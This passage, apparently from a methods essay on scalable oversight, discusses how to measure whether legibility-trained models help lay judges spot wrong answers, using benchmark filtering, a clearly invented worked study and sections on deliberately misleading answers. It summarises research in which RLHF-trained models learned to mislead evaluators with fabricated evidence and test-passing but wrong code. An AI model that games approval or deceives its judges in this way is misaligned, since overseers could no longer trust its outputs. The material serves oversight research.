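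Excluding participants can also distort a result. In the mathematics test, Kirchner and colleagues excluded four of the 75 contractors because their verdicts looked like guesses. If the other 71 averaged 80 percent accuracy and these four averaged 50, excluding them would raise the average by only 1.6 points. Each contractor judged solutions from every model, so the exclusions probably had little effect on the comparison between models. They would matter more if each person judged only one model, because people judging the least legible model would be the most likely to look as if they were guessing.

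### Questions on which experts agree

GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows the effect of selecting questions that experts agree on and non-experts get wrong. Specialists wrote the questions, and two other specialists and three skilled non-experts tried to answer each one. The non-experts could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average, but they scored only 34 percent, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent.

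The experts agreed with the question's writer 65 percent of the time. In a quarter of the disagreements, the expert described making a mistake, and counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74 percent. These percentages cover all the questions the team collected, before any filtering.

Most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualifies if most of the non-experts missed it and both experts got it right. It also qualifies if only one expert got it right and the other made a demonstrable mistake.

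This rule exaggerates the gap between non-experts and experts if researchers measure it with the same people whose answers were used to select the questions. Suppose non-experts had a 34 percent chance of answering each question correctly. More than 70 percent of the questions would pass the non-expert half of the rule, and those same non-experts would have answered only 20 percent of the surviving questions correctly. They would seem to do worse than guessing, even though these questions were no harder than the rest. The experts would score close to 100 percent because the rule selects questions they answered correctly. A study that borrows Diamond questions therefore needs new non-experts to measure the baseline and new experts to measure *B*<sub>E</sub>.

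Selecting questions on which experts agree also favours questions that are easy to settle. Clinicians will mostly agree that a particular dose is dangerous with a blood thinner, but they may disagree about whether two days of a low dose is a reasonable risk for a woman of 80 who can't sleep because of the pain. Selecting for agreement keeps the first question and drops the second. One fact often decides the questions that remain, and a legible page can help by stating that fact and naming a place to look it up. A reader judging the low dose would have to weigh several considerations, and stating each one clearly might not help much. A gain on agreed questions may therefore not extend to contested open-ended work, where people may most want a model's help.

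GPQA is even further from open-ended work because its questions have four fixed options. If judges did better on GPQA with a legibility-trained model, that would be evidence that the benefit transfers to a new subject, but not that it transfers to open-ended answers.

Expert agreement doesn't guarantee that a question is sound. One GPQA question on quantum computing misused a technical term and contained an error in a formula. An expert who had answered the question incorrectly later accepted the intended answer, and noted that a solver could reach it by ruling out the other options. Two experts can also share the question writer's misconception. The proportion of sound questions in Diamond is therefore probably higher than 74 percent but below 100.

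Researchers can't avoid this filter entirely, since judges need a label to be scored against. But they can report how many questions they dropped because experts disagreed, and give separate results for outputs on which all the experts agreed and those on which only a majority did. For disputed outputs, Phang and colleagues propose collecting more labels and asking models to predict how the labels divide, a method that also works for human judges. If three of five clinicians would accept a page of advice, a judge who gives it a 55 percent chance of being acceptable is closer to the clinicians' split than one who gives it 95 percent. Five clinicians provide only a rough target, since a share based on so few people can easily be 20 points off. The score also measures how well judges predict expert opinion, not how well they recognise a correct answer, so it belongs in a separate table.

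### Questions the model answers both rightly and wrongly

To compare how judges treat correct and incorrect answers, it helps to have one of each for the same question. Otherwise, most correct answers will come from easy questions and most incorrect ones from hard questions, so judges could score well by noticing which questions look hard. Kirchner and colleagues therefore sampled 128 solutions to each problem and kept only problems with at least one correct and one incorrect solution, which removed around a third of the problems in each round.

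With so many samples, the filter removes only extreme cases. A problem that the model solves 95 percent of the time has about a one in 700 chance of producing 128 correct solutions, so it almost always stays in. Even a problem that the model solves 99 percent of the time stays in about 72 percent of the time. A study of medical advice would probably not have experts label 128 answers to every question. With four answers per question, the filter would remove about four out of five questions that the model gets right 95 percent of the time.

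The selection of questions can distort the result when each model has its own set. Suppose there are equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, and judges' balanced accuracy is 90 percent on the easy ones, 75 percent on the medium and 60 percent on the hard, whichever model wrote the answer. Suppose also that the legibility-trained model is the weaker of the two, as it was in mathematics.

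| Questions | Judges' balanced accuracy | Legibility-trained model | Correctness-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | Sometimes wrong, so kept | Always right, so dropped |
| Medium | 75% | Sometimes wrong, so kept | Sometimes wrong, so kept |
| Hard | 60% | Always wrong, so dropped | Sometimes wrong, so kept |
| Average on kept questions | | 82.5% | 67.5% |

Legibility training appears to raise judges' accuracy by 15 points, even though judges do equally well with both models on every question. The whole difference arises because the weaker model was tested on easier questions. Balanced accuracy does not remove this difference because it corrects for the share of correct answers, not for question difficulty.

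Kirchner and colleagues do not make clear whether they tested every model on the same problems. If they applied the filter to each model separately, the correctness-trained model, which was the most accurate, would have been tested on the hardest problems. That would exaggerate how much harder its solutions were to judge. The model also became more accurate over the rounds of legibility training, so the problems would have become harder each round, and the contractors' true improvement would be larger than the paper reports. The size of either effect is unknown. If the filter removes a third of the problems for each of two models, at least half of the problems left for one model are also left for the other. The invented example above has this minimum overlap. With 128 samples per problem, the real overlap was probably much greater.

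Researchers can simply keep only the questions that both models sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong. In the example, that leaves the medium questions, and judges score 75 percent with both models, but the result then covers only questions of medium difficulty. Researchers can learn more by sorting the whole pool by difficulty beforehand and comparing the models within each level. They should judge difficulty with a model that isn't part of the comparison. Phang and colleagues ran their filter with 18 different models and found that filtering with a particular model hurt that model's own ranking disproportionately, and that no model rose in the ranking when it did the filtering.

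Choosing questions by a model's earlier answers can also cause regression to the mean. Suppose a model answers every question wrong 30 percent of the time. If researchers ask each question once and keep the ones it got wrong, its next answers to those questions will still be wrong only 30 percent of the time. Recchia and colleagues chose their questions using GPT-3.5's earlier answers, and in some conversations the model then argued for the right answer where it had earlier been wrong. In a test of legibility training, if researchers picked questions that the correctness-trained model got wrong, kept those wrong answers, and had the legibility-trained model write new ones, it would look more accurate than it is. Both models should write new answers after the selection, and experts should label the exact text that judges will read.

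Few questions pass this filter when the model is strong. GPT-4 scored 39 percent on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out, and *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that later models have done much better. A model that scored 95 percent would give only about ten wrong answers, some of which might be due to faults in the questions. The filter also removes every question that a model always gets wrong. Those questions matter a great deal in practice, because asking the model again doesn't expose the mistake, and the reader has only the text to judge by.

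### Balanced samples and the model's own error rate

A balanced sample contains equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, while a natural sample contains them in the model's usual proportion. When a model is usually right, a balanced sample gives a much more precise estimate of the false acceptance rate from the same number of verdicts. Recchia and colleagues note the same advantage in ordinary consultancy.

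Researchers can estimate natural performance from a balanced sample by reweighting it to account for how often the model fails each question. A model's mistakes cluster on hard questions, but a sample with one correct and one incorrect answer per question includes as many mistakes from an easy question as from a hard one. If the model fails one problem once in 128 attempts and another 64 times, each contributes one wrong answer to the sample, although the second would produce 64 times as many in ordinary use. The formula for plain accuracy, with the model's natural share of correct answers as *p*, would be enough if every question were equally difficult.

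To correct for this, researchers need an estimate of how often the model answers each question correctly, which they can get from repeated samples. Let *p*<sub>q</sub> be that share for question *q*, and let *a*<sub>q</sub> and *f*<sub>q</sub> be the shares of correct and incorrect answers to it that judges accept. Adding up over all the questions gives:

natural *a* = Σ(*p*<sub>q</sub> × *a*<sub>q</sub>) / Σ*p*<sub>q</sub>

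natural *f* = Σ((1 − *p*<sub>q</sub>) × *f*<sub>q</sub>) / Σ(1 − *p*<sub>q</sub>)

Each correct answer counts in proportion to how often the model gets that question right, and each incorrect answer in proportion to how often the model gets it wrong. Suppose a study has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 80 | 20 |
| Model is right | 95% | 40% |
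| Judges accept correct answers | 90% | 60% |
| Judges accept incorrect answers | 20% | 60% |

If judges see one correct and one incorrect answer to every question, they accept 84 percent of the correct answers and 28 percent of the incorrect ones, for a balanced accuracy of 78 percent. In ordinary use, the model would answer 84 of the 100 questions correctly, 76 of them easy, and 16 incorrectly, 12 of them hard. Judges would then accept 87 percent of the correct answers and 50 percent of the incorrect ones, for a balanced accuracy of 69 percent. The false acceptance rate in the balanced sample is therefore little more than half the rate in ordinary use.

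For someone who relies on the judges, the share of accepted answers that are correct may matter more. It is 75 percent in the balanced sample and 90 percent in ordinary use. The ordinary-use figure is only six points higher than the 84 percent that would result from accepting every answer.

In the reweighted example, three-quarters of the weight in the false acceptance rate falls on 20 hard questions, so the estimate is less precise than one would expect from the total number of verdicts. Researchers who plan to reweight should include extra hard questions from the start. They should also use the same weights for both models when comparing legibility, for instance by averaging the two models' values of *p*<sub>q</sub>. If each model has its own weights, the more accurate model's mistakes will come from harder questions, and its false acceptance rate may rise for that reason alone. Researchers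 can then repeat the calculation with each model's own weights to estimate what users of that model would experience.

Reweighting assumes that judges would accept each kind of answer at the same rate if mistakes were rarer, but people who expect fewer mistakes may be less suspicious. Testing a smaller group of judges on answers with the natural rate of mistakes can show whether the reweighted estimate is roughly right.

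The formulas also can't account for questions left out of the sample. Questions the model always gets right have no incorrect answers to judge, but they supply many of the correct answers that people see. Researchers can have judges read some of these answers and include them in natural *a*. They should include answers to questions the model always gets wrong in natural *f* in the same way.

### Questions with a persuasive wrong answer

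A wrong answer that nobody would believe is a poor test of oversight, so researchers may want to keep only questions that have a persuasive wrong answer. They might ask a language model to write the strongest case for a wrong answer, show it to pilot judges, and drop the question if most of them recognize that the answer is wrong. Researchers need the pilot judges because a model's strongest case may still be unconvincing, as in the pilots with Python code.

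This filter selects the cases in which oversight is most likely to fail. If 30 percent of questions pass and judges accept 60 percent of the wrong answers to them, the 60 percent measures how judges do on dangerous questions, not on medical advice in general. The filter may also bias the result against legibility training. Wrong answers are probably easiest to make persuasive when the deciding fact is outside the text, as with a drug interaction, and clear writing is likely to help least on those questions. Questions that invite contradictions or arithmetic slips would tend to drop out, because lay readers can catch those errors more easily.

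A more serious bias arises when researchers choose questions using persuasive wrong answers from one of the models being compared. Suppose half of each model's wrong answers fool 70 percent of judges and the other half fool 10 percent, so both models have a false acceptance rate of 40 percent. Suppose also that whether one model's wrong answer to a question is persuasive doesn't depend on whether the other's is. The researchers show the correctness-trained model's wrong answers to three pilot judges and keep the questions where at least two accept them.

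About 97 percent of the kept answers are then persuasive ones. New judges accept 68 percent of these wrong answers from the correctness-trained model, but only 40 percent of the legibility-trained model's wrong answers to the same questions. Legibility training appears to cut the false acceptance rate by 28 percentage points even though it has had no effect. Recruiting new judges doesn't remove this bias, because the researchers selected the correctness-trained model's answers for being persuasive, and those answers tend to persuade new judges too.

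It is safer to have a third model, or a person, write the wrong answers used for the filter, and then to discard those answers. Both models under test then write new answers to the questions that pass. The third model shouldn't come from the same family as either of them, since related models may be good at defending the same mistakes. The legibility-trained and correctness-trained models will usually share a starting model, so there is usually only one family to avoid.

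*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of medical safety, kept only harmful questions that models from at least two of five families had refused to answer. To check whether this favoured those families, it compared the safety scores of 15 of their models with those of three models from other families on 2,345 questions. Researchers could adapt this check to a test of legibility training by comparing judges' results on questions chosen with the help of one outside model and on questions chosen with the help of another. If the gain from legibility training depends on which outside model was used, the selection of questions is probably responsible for part of it.

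### Fixing the questions and testing the ones left out

Researchers should fix the pool of medical questions before legibility training starts and keep it away from the people who train the model. Otherwise, developers could try several versions of the training and keep the one that happens to do best on those questions. The filters for non-expert mistakes and expert agreement on reference answers can also run before training. A filter that depends on the trained models' answers has to run afterward, but researchers can write down its exact rule in advance, including how many answers each model will write and what happens to a question that only one model answers both ways.

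Every condition should use the same questions, including the baselines without a model. A group that judges the bare recommendation on easier questions will look better than it should. If one model refuses to answer a question or exceeds a length limit, the researchers should either remove that question from every condition or count the failure in that model's results. Removing the question only for that model would again give the conditions different questions.

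Judges should also evaluate answers to a random sample of the excluded questions. Suppose a filter on non-expert mistakes keeps 200 of 500 questions, and legibility training raises balanced accuracy by 8 points on them. If the gain on the excluded questions is only 1 point, the average gain across all 500, weighted equally, is 3.8 points. A developer deciding whether to train a medical assistant this way would need the 3.8-point figure, while a researcher asking whether the method can work on hard questions would care more about the 8-point figure. Balanced accuracy is undefined for a question that was excluded because the model was always right or always wrong, but the researchers can still report how often judges accepted the answers in each of these groups.

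## A complete study with numbers, including deliberately misleading answers

Suppose a research group has trained a model on school mathematics to write checkable solutions, and wants to know whether laypeople can also judge its open-ended answers more accurately. This study and its results are invented for illustration.

### The design

The group picks four held-out domains and writes 40 questions in each, 160 in all. Two domains give the judge most of the evidence: questions about a contract the judge can read in full, and one-page experiment designs. The other two, drug interactions and income tax, depend on facts outside the text.

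The researchers sample each model repeatedly until they have one correct and one incorrect answer to every question that both models give of their own accord. Judges then read each answer in one of three presentations:

- the correctness-trained model's usual explanation;
- the correctness-trained model's explanation when told to write clearly;
- the legibility-trained model's explanation, with the same instruction to write clearly.

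That makes 960 texts. The researchers recruit 120 judges, randomly assign 40 to each presentation, and give each judge 32 texts, eight from each domain. The judges know that half of the answers are correct. The study produces 3,840 judgements, or 1,280 per presentation, and four judges read each text. No judge sees a question twice, even with a different answer, because the first answer could reveal whether the second is correct.

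*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) used a similar design. Its participants knew enough to follow an explanation but could not check the answer. Each person's questions included two problems answered correctly and two answered incorrectly, all drawn at random from a large collection so that the findings would not depend on a few hand-picked examples.

At ten minutes per text, the judges work for 640 hours in total. Labelling takes another 480 hours if three experts each spend half an hour on each of the 320 underlying answers. Checking that the three presentations of each answer make the same claims takes additional time. A further 40 judges check school-mathematics solutions, 20 for each trained model, to confirm that the training worked in its own subject.

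The main study gives these results.

| Presentation | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-trained | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Prompted to be clear | 82% | 44% | 69% |
| Legibility-trained | 84% | 40% | 72% |

### How uncertain the result is

If all the judgements were independent, the standard error of the 7-point difference between 65 and 72 percent would be:

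√(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,280 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 1,280) = 0.018

The standard error is 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.4 to 10.6 points. But the judgements are not independent. A careful judge is right more often across all 32 texts, and most readers miss a well-hidden mistake. So 32 verdicts from one person contain less information than one verdict each from 32 people.

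The size of this effect depends on two correlations. Let ρ<sub>J</sub> be the correlation between two verdicts by the same judge, where each verdict counts as right or wrong, and let ρ<sub>T</sub> be the correlation between two verdicts on the same text. With 32 verdicts per judge and four per text, the variance grows by a factor of about:

1 + 31 × ρ<sub>J</sub> + 3 × ρ<sub>T</sub>

Even small correlations, such as a ρ<sub>J</sub> of 0.02 and a ρ<sub>T</sub> of 0.13, double the variance of the estimated gain. The standard error rises to 2.6 points, and the confidence interval widens to between 1.9 and 12.1. The 1,280 judgements per presentation give the same precision as 640 independent ones. If the true gain is 7 points, the chance that the study detects it falls from 97 percent to 77 percent.

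For the same number of judgements, it is better to recruit more judges and give each one fewer texts. With the same correlations, 80 judges per presentation reading 16 texts each would lower the standard error to 2.4 points, while 20 judges reading 64 each would raise it to 3.0. Letting every judge see all three presentations would cancel much of the difference between judges, but it would weaken the blinding.

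The false acceptance rate is less certain than balanced accuracy, partly because it uses half as many verdicts. Judges also differ in how trusting they are. A trusting judge gains about as much accuracy on correct answers as they lose on incorrect ones, so these differences partly cancel in balanced accuracy but not in the false acceptance rate. If two verdicts by one judge on incorrect answers have a correlation of 0.10, the 10-point fall from 50 to 40 percent has an interval from about 1 to 19 points.

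The comparison with the prompted explanations is inconclusive because the gain is 3 points, with an interval from −2 to 8. The group would need nearly six times as many judges and texts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points. The study would be too small to detect that gain reliably even if the group dropped the usual explanations and divided all the judges between the other two presentations.

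### A model with judges, questions and domains

Instead of assuming a correlation, researchers can estimate it with a mixed-effects model. A suitable one predicts whether a judge accepts a text:

log-odds of acceptance = *t* + *d* × *C* + judge + question + domain

Here *C* is ½ for a correct answer and −½ for an incorrect one. Each presentation has its own *t*, which measures how readily judges accept answers, and its own *d*, which, like *d*′, measures how well they tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Before adjusting for judges and questions, *d* is 1.39 for the correctness-trained presentation, 1.76 for the prompted one and 2.06 for the legibility-trained one.

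The last three terms are random effects. The model treats the 120 judges as a sample from a larger population, estimates how much people in that population vary, and widens the uncertainty to match. It does the same for questions and domains. But a plain domain term only allows judges to be more accepting in one domain than in another. To test whether the *gain* differs between domains, the model must also let *d* vary by domain for each presentation, and by judge and question if there are enough data.

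Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a related statistical model to compare how far AI systems and people could shift strangers' opinions on British policy. They included random effects for the persuaders and for the people they tried to persuade, because many people took part in several conversations. They treated the ten policy issues as fixed, so the main estimate describes only those ten and doesn't account for how much other issues might differ. When they checked each issue separately, AI had the advantage on all ten, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points.

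### What four domains can support

Suppose the 7-point average gain over the correctness-trained presentation consists of 12 points on contracts, 9 on experiments, 5 on tax and 2 on drug interactions. The interval from 1.9 to 12.1 still applies to the average for these four domains. To generalize to open-ended work, however, the group has to treat the four gains as a sample of four. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, and with so few values the 95 percent interval for the average gain across similar domains runs from 0 to 14. If the group repeated the study in a fifth domain, the measured gain could plausibly fall anywhere between −9 and 23.

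The pattern is consistent with legible writing helping mainly when the evidence is on the page, but each domain's gain has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance alone could easily produce a spread this large. More questions in the same four domains would make these estimates more precise but wouldn't show how well the method works in other domains. For a broad claim, 20 domains with eight questions each would be more informative than four with 40 each, although the group would have to find experts in all 20.

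The four domains also have to be a fair sample of the subjects the study draws conclusions about. Researchers tend to choose subjects where experts agree and participants are easy to recruit. Even a consistent gain across such subjects would support only a cautious claim about other subjects with the same features.

### Why ordinary mistakes are not enough

The incorrect answers in the main study come from the models' attempts to answer correctly. Some look convincing, but nobody selected them for that. They are therefore a weak test of soundness, which also covers answers written to deceive. Soundness matters to developers even if no model ever deceives deliberately, because training a model on people's approval can favour wrong answers that look right.

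Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model according to an automatic estimate of how much people would approve of its output. They trained models with about seven billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. For the story questions, they tried two rewards, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and one based on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed its two simplest tests, because people in a pilot mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

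Thirty-five freelancers then judged the story answers, with three minutes and access to the story. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes and the ability to run them. The study used 250 questions per task. Evaluators did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training, and nobody saw a question twice. The false acceptance rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so that both rates refer to the same questions.

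| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 points more often. The evaluators did not seem to be trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. According to Wen and colleagues, the trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less, while the trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong,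 which suggests that their mistakes are a fairly easy test for judges.

Whether ordinary RLHF would have this effect is in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the training set-up may explain much of the result. The code cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward arguments for being plausible but not for being true. When Chandna and colleagues switched to a newer model and restored the full stories, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The original researchers told them that the limited information was part of the design, because people often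 can't check a long source either.

Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so we don't know how often people would accept their repaired model's mistakes. The original verdicts are still evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a model that was rewarded in training for looking right to a judge that couldn't check its answers. Lay readers of medical advice often can't check it either. We don't know how large the effect would be in a well-built training system.

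Research on persuasion gives a further reason to test misleading answers, though it doesn't measure how accurately people judge them. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence, both compared with an unrelated chat. The effects on opinion shrank greatly over time, with AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

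These experiments tested persuasion on policy opinions and charitable giving, which have no correct answers, so they did not measure whether people can judge correctness. Two findings still affect the design of a misleading condition. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human typing speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups, the number of such claims closely tracked how persuasive each type of persuader was, though this correlation doesn't prove that the number of claims caused the persuasion. People also seemed largely unable to notice inaccuracy, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. A misleading page of medical advice might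 therefore persuade readers by the number of claims it makes, so researchers should hold the length of the texts constant and count the claims in each.

### Adding the misleading answers

For the further condition, the researchers choose one wrong answer to each of the 160 questions and have each model argue for it as convincingly as it can. Only the legibility-trained model has practiced this, in its sneaky role, so if judges accepted more of its misleading answers, the cause could be that practice rather than a clear style. The researchers therefore give the correctness-trained model a comparable amount of training in defending wrong answers, and use that version only to write the misleading texts. Experts confirm that all the misleading texts are wrong.

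Sixty new judges, 20 per presentation, each read 16 correct answers from the main study and 16 misleading ones. The main study's judges can't also do this part, because they have already seen the questions and a series of skilful lies could make them suspicious of everything. Afterwards, the researchers tell the judges which answers were false, which is especially important for advice about drugs.

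This gives 320 verdicts on misleading answers for each presentation. If the variance doubles again, the standard error of a difference in false acceptance is about 5.6 points, and the study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 16 points. That is enough to detect effects as large as the 18 to 24 points that Wen and colleagues reported, but the study could easily miss a 5-point rise.

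*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) is a precedent for testing honest and dishonest persuasion on the same questions. People took a ten-question quiz while a person or a language model tried to steer them towards the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. Because the questions had known answers, the researchers could measure how much honest persuasion raised accuracy and how much deception lowered it.

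### The agent score difference

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a score for how far a method of oversight favours truthful answers over deceptive ones. A model argues for the true answer, and the judge then gives a probability *p*<sub>true</sub> that this answer is right. In a separate run, the model argues for the false answer, and the judge gives a probability *p*<sub>false</sub> that the false answer is right. The agent score difference is:

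ASD = ln(*p*<sub>true</sub>) − ln(*p*<sub>false</sub>)

If judges believe the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the score is 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1 because they come from different runs. A positive score means that a model does better at convincing the judge by telling the truth, and a negative score means that it does better by lying.

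Sudhir and colleagues designed the score so that it gives no credit for deference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer on more than 90 percent of a sample of school mathematics problems, so a judge who always believed it would look accurate. But both probabilities would be 1, so the agent score difference would be zero.

The logarithm becomes infinite when a judge gives a probability of zero, so the team used a version based on squared errors for its results, which simplifies to 2 × (*p*<sub>true</sub> − *p*<sub>false</sub>). With plain accept-or-reject verdicts on the same answers, this equals four times balanced accuracy minus 2, so it ranks the presentations in the same order as balanced accuracy. The score adds something to the worked study only if judges state probabilities and the false answers come from a model trying to convince them.

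The group can calculate it by asking all judges for the probability that each text is correct. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every judge gives the same probability to answers of the same kind.

| | Correctness-trained | Legibility-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to correct answers | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Probability given to ordinary mistakes | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Probability given to misleading answers | 0.54 | 0.62 |
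| Score against ordinary mistakes | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Score against misleading answers (ASD) | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Legible writing helps judges with ordinary mistakes here but makes deception somewhat more effective. Judges still believe true answers more than false ones with both models. The main study alone would not show a developer that deception had become more effective.

In their own experiment, Sudhir and colleagues used 100 school mathematics questions with invented wrong answers, and a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. On a scale from −2 to 2, the judge scored 1.24 with no argument, 1.23 after reading a single argument, and between 1.37 and 1.42 after a debate. When the judge could question a lone adviser, it scored between 0.28 and 0.37. Reading a single argument is the closest of these conditions to the worked study, and it gave no advantage over reading nothing. The experiment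 was small and no people took part. Like the misleading condition in the worked study, it also relied on current models to imitate deception when told to, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might do it differently.

Lies can nearly always succeed on a few questions even when the average score is good, so the team also suggests looking at the worst scores. The worked study has only two verdicts on each misleading answer, which is too few to do this question by question. It could instead compare domains, or have many more judges read the misleading answers to ten of the questions.

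### What each pattern of results would mean

Before it collects any verdicts, the group should write down how it will interpret each pattern and the smallest gain it would consider worthwhile. Otherwise an inconclusive result is easy to misread. The 3-point gain over prompted explanations has an interval from −2 to 8, which includes both zero and gains that a developer would want, so it doesn't show that training beats a prompt or that the advantage has vanished. The group can conclude that a gain has vanished only if the whole interval lies below the smallest worthwhile gain.

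Balanced accuracy can also rise from 65 to 72 percent for different reasons. In the invented results, judges accept 4 percentage points more of the correct answers and 10 points fewer of the incorrect ones. They would also reach 72 percent if they accepted 94 percent of correct answers and still accepted 50 percent of incorrect ones.

More than one of the patterns in the table can occur at once.

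| Pattern | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Judges improve on mathematics but not in the four held-out domains | The training works, but its benefit does not transfer to these subjects. If the contract and experiment domains show no gain either, missing facts are probably not the only obstacle. |
| Judges accept more correct answers but just as many incorrect ones | People waste less good advice, which has some value. They catch no more errors, so the model is no safer to rely on. |
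| Judges do better than with the usual explanations, but no better than with prompted ones | A clear instruction provides the benefit at almost no cost. Legibility training would need some other advantage, such as better resistance to misleading answers. |
| Judges catch more ordinary mistakes but accept as many misleading answers as before, or more | Legible writing helps people oversee a model that is trying to be right. It gives no protection against one that has learned to look right, and may make such a model more dangerous. |
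| Judges improve in all four domains, on correct, incorrect and misleading answers, and against prompted explanations | This is good evidence of transfer to these domains, for judges like these and for deception of this strength. The next study should use new domains and a stronger attempt to mislead. |
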